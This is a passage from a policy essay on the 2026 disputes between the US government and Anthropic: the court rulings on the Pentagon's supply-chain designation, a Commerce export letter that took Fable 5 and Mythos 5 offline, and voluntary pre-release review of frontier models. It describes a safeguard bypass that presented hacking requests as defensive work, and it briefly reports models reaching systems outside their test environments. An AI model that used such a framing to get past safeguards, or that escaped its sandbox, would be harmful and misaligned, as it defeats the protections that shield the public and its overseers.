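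Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed in that officials said they no longer trusted it. When Lin asked why, the reasons they gave were largely the company's questions about how the military used Claude and its public criticism of the department's terms.

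The department had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered. He asserted that none would work but discussed no alternatives. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

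The government responded to the retaliation claim by arguing that Anthropic had only refused a contract term, and that officials would have seen the same risk if it had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that Anthropic's public explanation of its two exclusions was protected speech, even though it concerned a negotiation. The exclusions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Hegseth first raised a designation after the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

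Part of the government's argument also weakened its defence. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might tamper with a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the any-lawful-use clause would not have removed the danger, and Anthropic's refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

Courts usually give officials more freedom to react to speech when the government is acting as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this leeway did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending its own contracts, and said Anthropic would have won even if it had applied. She also found that the government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a danger and making it ineligible for federal work. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the claim about switching Claude off.

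Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that the President had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. She still ruled against the order, because its purpose was to punish speech and Anthropic had no chance to respond. A President with a lawful reason might therefore be able to give a similar order.

### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 25 September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Both are Trump appointees who questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

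The definition in section 4713 mentions sabotage and malicious functions, but it also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written by a lawyer at a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority held that "manipulate" can mean simply to control something skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. The majority therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," since neither meaning requires a bad motive.

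On that reading, the facts favoured the department. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

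The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In the majority's view, it was for the President and the Secretary to decide how to balance the risks of using a restricted model against those of using an unrestricted one.

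Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition. She concluded from the law's wording and history that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product. Under that reading, a mapping company whose licence openly forbids the use of its maps for targeting could now be a supply-chain risk.

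### Deference and motive

Both courts accepted that they should give extra weight to the government's judgement on national security, but they differed over which questions that covers. A judge is badly placed to say how dangerous it is for a model to refuse a task during combat, but can check whether Anthropic is able to switch Claude off remotely or whether the right official wrote the risk assessment. Just Security similarly argues that courts should compare the government's stated reason with the record and ask for a better explanation when the two do not match.

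This approach would still leave the department considerable discretion. Lin examined one case in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin gave the incident little weight because nobody suspected malice. A military planner could reasonably take it more seriously, since a refusal at the wrong moment does the same damage whatever caused it.

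The supplier's motive matters if "supply-chain risk" requires an intention to do harm. In the 2018 law, the word "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, which supports Katsas's reading. Henderson can answer that courts normally read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and this list starts with sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the alternative has no clear limit. Almost every software licence forbids something, so the Secretary's opinion of which restrictions are unreasonable would determine who is a risk.

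The officials' motive matters to the retaliation claim, and the two courts drew opposite conclusions about it from largely the same events, partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which are the hardest measures to explain as purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion, which keeps Claude out of military supply chains and looks much more like a customer's choice. Anthropic's refusal may have caused the department to drop Claude, and its public criticism may have caused the officials to go much further.

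### What applies now

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the department and its contractors cannot use Claude in the work it covers. Lin's ruling for Anthropic in California concerned the other measures. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Michael could therefore insist in early September, after the ruling, that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

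| Measure | Whom it affected | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the department's own use of Claude | The department | Lawful if done through normal purchasing rules |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | The department and its contractors, for covered work | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers to national security systems | Set aside by Lin |
| The President's order | Federal agencies | Lin granted an injunction against agencies carrying it out |
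| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Every company doing business with the military | Set aside by Lin; the government concedes it had no statutory basis |

Lin refused to delay her injunction for even seven days, noting that the government had obeyed her earlier order for five months without reporting any harm. The government had appealed that earlier order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, on 2 April. Both sides then asked the appeals court to wait for the ruling in Washington.

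On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Granting the request would not by itself lift the exclusion. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the dispute.

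The government has meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed collaborating on Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. These dealings are hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own software, and they fit better with a narrower worry about contract limits. An agency can value a model for finding software flaws and still not want a supplier's restrictions in its weapons systems.

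### Why a military should not depend on a supplier's veto

If Anthropic can decide which lawful operations its product supports, a private company is making part of the country's defence policy. Voters can remove a President, and Congress can cut off money for a war or forbid a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei, and the company's opponents cannot vote it out. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer of AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

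Contract terms also leave some cases unclear, and a commander can't stop during an attack to ask whether a partly automated missile defence counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Even if a supplier always agreed, asking it would take time. If ten suppliers each had different exclusions, officers would have to know which rules applied to each part of a system before using it.

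The department was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a software contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei confirmed before the February posts that the company had no objection. But an officer planning the next operation might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to that one.

These are good reasons for the department to insist on its clause and to avoid depending on any single lab, but they are not evidence that a lab that declines the clause is dangerous. Anthropic had said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

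### Why a supplier should be free to decline

A company often knows best where its own product fails. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude makes mistakes, and in this use a mistake could kill the wrong people. Similarly, an engineering firm that refused to certify a bridge for heavy tanks would be describing the bridge's limits without claiming a veto over the army's movements, and the army could still find another bridge.

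His objection to mass surveillance was more political, and the case for letting a company act on it is that people in a free country may refuse to help the government do things that are legal but that they think wrong. Former national security officials made this point in a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law. They accepted that the government could drop Anthropic for a product it preferred, but argued that the government could not punish the company for its speech or its conscientious beliefs about dangerous uses of its system.

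A company has little freedom to decline if doing so brings a public finding that it endangers the nation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. If the government punishes people for raising problems with a product, it will hear about fewer problems, including from those who know when a model is unfit for combat.

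### Refusing to buy and punishing

The two principles are compatible for most purposes. The department can avoid a supplier's veto by buying from someone else, and the supplier can keep its terms if it accepts losing the business. Lin accepted this, and her orders did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers lawfully.

A refusal to buy affects only the government's own purchases. Hegseth's ban went further because it would have controlled how contractors spent their own money on work unrelated to the military. The President's order concerned federal purchases, but it extended to agencies that would never use Claude in a weapon, and he announced it as a judgement on the company's politics.

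Subcontracts are harder to control than direct purchases. If the department stops buying Claude, a prime contractor could still build it into a targeting system and sell that system to the department under Anthropic's terms. The department is entitled to keep Claude out of its systems, and the government argued that ordinary purchasing powers might not be enough to do so. Lin noted that purchasing rules already limit subcontracts with companies that the government has formally barred. But barring a company requires a separate process with its own findings and protections, and the rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products. The department could also require in each contract that the system contain no component whose licence restricts lawful military use.

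A contract term that excluded every lab with restrictions like Anthropic's would meet the department's need without accusing the company of anything, and Anthropic could become eligible again by changing its terms. A supply-chain designation does more harm because it signals to banks, customers and foreign governments that the company is a security threat. That extra harm is justified if officials have evidence of sabotage, but if they object only to a contract clause, refusing to buy would protect the military just as well.

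The distinction is less useful when no other supplier has a comparable model. The military then loses something by refusing to buy, so officials have a reason to force the supplier to change its mind. If the government did this with an order under the Defense Production Act, it would at least be honest about what it wanted. Officials would have to argue that they needed the model, pay for it, and defend their reading of the Act in court.

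## Export-control orders against a single company's models

The Pentagon's measures limited who could use Claude for government work. In June 2026, a private letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for all customers worldwide. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

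### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The officials cited a national security concern without defining it. Fortune (2026) describes the demand as a choice between fixing the problem and removing the models.

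In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to send either model abroad or share it with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Allies got no exception, and President Trump refused one to the British prime minister, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

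The order still allowed American citizens to use both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Ohio. Many businesses had built Claude into their own software, and they would also have had to find out which of their staff were foreign. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

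The Commerce Department then loosened the order in two steps.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign destinations and foreign nationals | Same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign staff | Still restricted |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The 26 June list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply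 them.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Beyond this fix, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff and computing power to government testing, and share its reports on misuse with the government before publishing them.

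### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, normally restricts a type of product by publishing a rule. It can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without a public draft or comments. Such a letter is useful when officials learn that a shipment is about to reach a foreign weapons programme, because a rule would come too late and might alert the buyer.

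The bureau has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. For example, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD received notices in late August 2022, and the bureau published general controls on 7 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

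The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and needed none.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

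Both legal grounds are open to question. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. On section 744.22(b), Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every country. The government could answer that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in Canada.

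### Whether using a model is an export

Neither power helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something the regulations control. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Plans for a missile engine count, for instance, because someone could use them to build the engine. Lutnick did not say what the other item was in Anthropic's case.

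A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, are the easiest part to fit into this scheme, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration wrote controls on some weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned them that May. Mayer Brown notes that if the June letter controlled the models themselves rather than their weights or code, it was the first time the Commerce Department had done so.

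Remote use is harder to call an export because the weights stay on the server. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. Inside the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. However, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

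Cloud companies had relied for years on three opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security. In the first, the bureau (2009) concluded that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no controlled software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It would still need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help someone make chemical weapons, for example.

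In the second opinion, from 2011, the bureau took the view that a cloud provider was not exporting its customers' data by employing foreign IT administrators to maintain the system. In the third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), it applied its 2009 reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading. It found "no export of software" in such a service, but added that there "may be export of technology".

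That last remark gives the government an argument. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework at least plausible, partly because a model's answers might be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the information needed to build a hacking tool, the user would have received something much more specific than computing power. The bureau can also say that its opinions cover only the facts companies described at the time, and in 2009 no company described a service that could write attack code.

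This argument supports blocking dangerous answers more than blocking the whole model. Most people were not asking Fable 5 for such answers, but the letter restricted the models rather than any category of answer. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous requests from the rest.

The government might also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of copying its models this way. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from the compiled code that computers run. That is also possible with effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled code.

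Commerce's case is therefore strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Anthropic could have tested that reading by leaving Fable 5 online, but it would have risked criminal penalties. It complied and negotiated, and one of its customers sued instead.

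Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce extend existing export controls to remote use of an item when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending at the end of June. The House vote is awkward for Commerce because the bill would grant much of the authority that Lutnick, five months later, assumed he already had. The bill does not prove that he lacked that authority, since legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

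### The case for an urgent response

Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had kept the first version of Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and now anyone could use a similar model, with its safeguards as the main barrier to misuse. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus's argument that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. The warning was also more credible because it came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic got into trouble.

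David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem and that he refused. Senior officials said the order was a last resort after they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A person briefed on Amodei's side of the conversations disputed Sacks's account and said Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns.

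Waiting for proof is also risky. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) notes that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so it may reasonably act before it is certain. If the bypass had exposed Mythos's full capabilities, attackers could have done serious harm during a weekend of investigation.

The bypass appears to have been much narrower than that. It involved presenting a request as routine defensive work on software. Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but several officials also told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

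Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon research, found the technique easy but denied that it was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. She argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, so a ban on finding flaws hurts defenders as well as attackers.

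Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict GPT-5.5. They should have restricted it too if they think a dangerous capability needs controlling even when other models have it.

The improved safeguards are weak evidence that the order was necessary, because Anthropic might have trained the same classifier with Fable 5 still online or during a short voluntary pause. Until 30 June, the order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from Fable 5, the model the company was trying to make safer.

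### The case for a grudge

Anthropic was already suing the administration over the supply-chain designation, and some officials were openly hostile to the company. The day after the letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Commerce had reviewed Fable 5 before its release and found no significant concerns. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

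The official explanation also shifted. Sacks blamed the bypass, while Lutnick's letter warned of military-intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere and did not mention cybersecurity. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offered a third explanation. Hoefer notes that it had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody had raised it with the company. The three explanations would be consistent if officials feared that Chinese spies would use the bypass. Still, a company that receives only the legal wording cannot tell what it has to fix.

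Other facts fit poorly with a plan to punish Anthropic. White House and intelligence officials had recently been advancing a classified contract between the company and the National Security Agency. On 19 June Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Officials also lifted the controls in less than three weeks, although keeping them in place as the company prepared to go public could have hurt it.

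A hurried reaction to a genuine warning probably explains the order better than hostility does, though hostility may still have influenced that reaction. After months of conflict, officials may have been readier to believe the worst about Anthropic's product and less patient with Amodei's objections than with another chief executive's.

### What would settle the question

The House members asked Lutnick for much of the missing evidence in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The most useful document would be the government's technical assessment of Fable 5. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. A written comparison showing that Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5 would strongly support the government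 if it was finished before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. If officials compared the models only afterwards, they acted without knowing whether the order would deny attackers anything.

Records of that Friday's calls could show whether Anthropic received Amazon's findings before the 90 minutes ran out, and whether Amodei refused to fix the problem or only disagreed about its severity. Internal messages might show whether anyone considered sending similar letters to other labs, or discussed the Pentagon dispute when deciding to send this one.

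Two weeks after its order to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. This suggests that officials' concern about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

No court had ruled on Commerce's reading of export law when the department withdrew the letter, so it could still try the same approach again. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't cooperate.

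## Voluntary review and government-requested limits on release

The review that Kessler wanted labs to cooperate with is voluntary, so a lab can legally decline to take part. President Trump provided for it in an executive order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

Whether a request is voluntary in practice depends on what a lab loses by refusing. A lab that declines an early government test should lose only the benefits of the test, such as expert help in finding flaws, not an export licence or a defence contract.

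### The June executive order

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the postponement followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely.

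The main change cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist who had been counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and thought the rest was much the same. The industry had therefore influenced the terms before the government asked it for anything.

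The order was also a reversal for Trump, who had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the change "a full circle", although Trump's version only invites developers to take part.

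Trump gave agencies until 1 August to build the new process. Summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) and in Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* describe how it should work:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
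2. The NSA's director uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other security officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so it apparently wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. A lab can't run a classified test itself to find out whether its model meets the threshold, although officials may share their assessments with developers.

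Some news reports, including the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), described the 30 days as a period before wider release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) more precisely describes them as a period before release to the other trusted partners. The limit does not cover the time when only those partners have the model, so a lab that followed every step could take much longer than 30 days to release it to ordinary customers.

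The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The disclaimer only prevents agencies from using the section as their authority for a licence. They keep every power they already had, including those under export law, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on. A President can also rewrite an executive order at any time.

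Cooksey noted that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary but with "mandatory implications". The review could become mandatory in practice without any change to the text. Federal buyers might come to prefer reviewed models, and a lab that skipped the review would look reckless if its model later caused harm.

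Agencies had finished the framework by early August, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part. Officials had already persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in late June when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Neither office has legal power over a product launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

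Axios's source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic switched off its models, so the Anthropic order did not start that cooperation.

But OpenAI had to answer soon after the order. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, twelve days after writing to Anthropic and while Fable 5 was still offline. He wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Altman would have had export controls in mind even if Lutnick did not mention them.

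The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 partners, and the government approved customers one by one. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work towards a more sustainable approach. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

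Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official, citing the June order's language on licensing, replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right that OpenAI did not legally need permission. But OpenAI had still let the government approve its first customers, and it launched widely only after further tests and meetings. Officials who ask to approve a customer list presumably expect the lab to follow their decision.

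The denial also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If the decision was entirely OpenAI's, a business that lost two weeks of access has no government act to challenge. If GPT-5.6 later helped someone carry out an attack, officials could say they had never cleared the model, while OpenAI could point to the government's tests.

After the launch, Altman was more positive about the process. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that he described "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". His comments suggest the review was somewhat useful. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI felt free to refuse, because Altman will need the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

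### Gold Eagle and the choice of customers

The June order also provided for a cybersecurity clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, to pool information about threats and software flaws. In July the clearinghouse became part of a dispute over who chooses a lab's first customers.

Anthropic had chosen who could use Mythos through its Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report of 17 July, which cited two people familiar with the matter, that both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary.

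Both accounts could be true if a lab is free to stay out of Gold Eagle but has to accept officials' choices once it joins. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a large change, but their account fits what happened in June, when Lutnick listed the organisations that could have Mythos 5.

Choosing customers gives officials more power than testing a model does. A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems before criminals get a similar tool, while its competitors have to wait. Officials may have good reasons for their choices, such as knowing that foreign spies have broken into a company the lab considers safe. But they could also favour a company whose owner supports the President. A rejected company would struggle to tell whether the reason was security or politics, or even whether the lab or the government had turned it down.

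### What refusing might cost

Officials may not need to threaten a lab to get its agreement. For example, suppose a lab expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model (an invented figure). If officials ask for a 13-day delay, the length of GPT-5.6's limited release, agreeing would cost the lab $260 million.

The lab worries that if it refuses, officials will later force it to withdraw the model for 18 days, as happened with Fable 5. It expects that this would cost it $1.36 billion, made up of $360 million in sales and $1 billion in contracts with customers who would no longer trust it to keep its models online.

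Let *p* be the chance of a shutdown if the lab refuses. Complying costs $260 million for certain, while refusing costs *p* × $1,360 million on average. If complying eliminates the risk, the two costs are equal when *p* = 260/1,360, or about 19%. A lab that cares only about expected revenue should refuse only if it thinks a shutdown is less likely than that.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

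| Change to the example | Refuse only if the chance of a shutdown is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 19% |
| The shutdown costs no contracts | 72% |
| Half of the sales lost to either interruption come back later | 11% |
| Complying only halves the risk of a shutdown | 38% |

The lost contracts make the largest difference. If a shutdown cost only 18 days of sales, the lab could refuse even when it thought a shutdown was more likely than not. When the wider business is at risk, even a fairly small chance of punishment makes complying cheaper. Before 12 June, a lab could reasonably have put that chance close to zero, because Commerce had never used export controls this way.

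Agreeing once may also lead to more requests. If a lab expects a second 13-day delay, complying costs $520 million and the threshold rises to 38%. A delay may cost even more if a competitor launches in the meantime.

The calculation leaves out safety. A lab that thinks two more weeks of testing are worth $260 million would agree to the delay even if refusing carried no risk. Outsiders would see the same delay whether the lab agreed for safety or under pressure, so a lab's compliance does not show that it felt pressure.

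### The 29 September accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a White House lunch on 29 September. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his name for AI, and a separate executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term in government use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

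The accord seems to have started with one of the labs. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner and later circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape the text. A company therefore drafted the standard by which the government would judge it, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

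Both sides needed to respond to a series of alarming incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The midterm elections were five weeks away.

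Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

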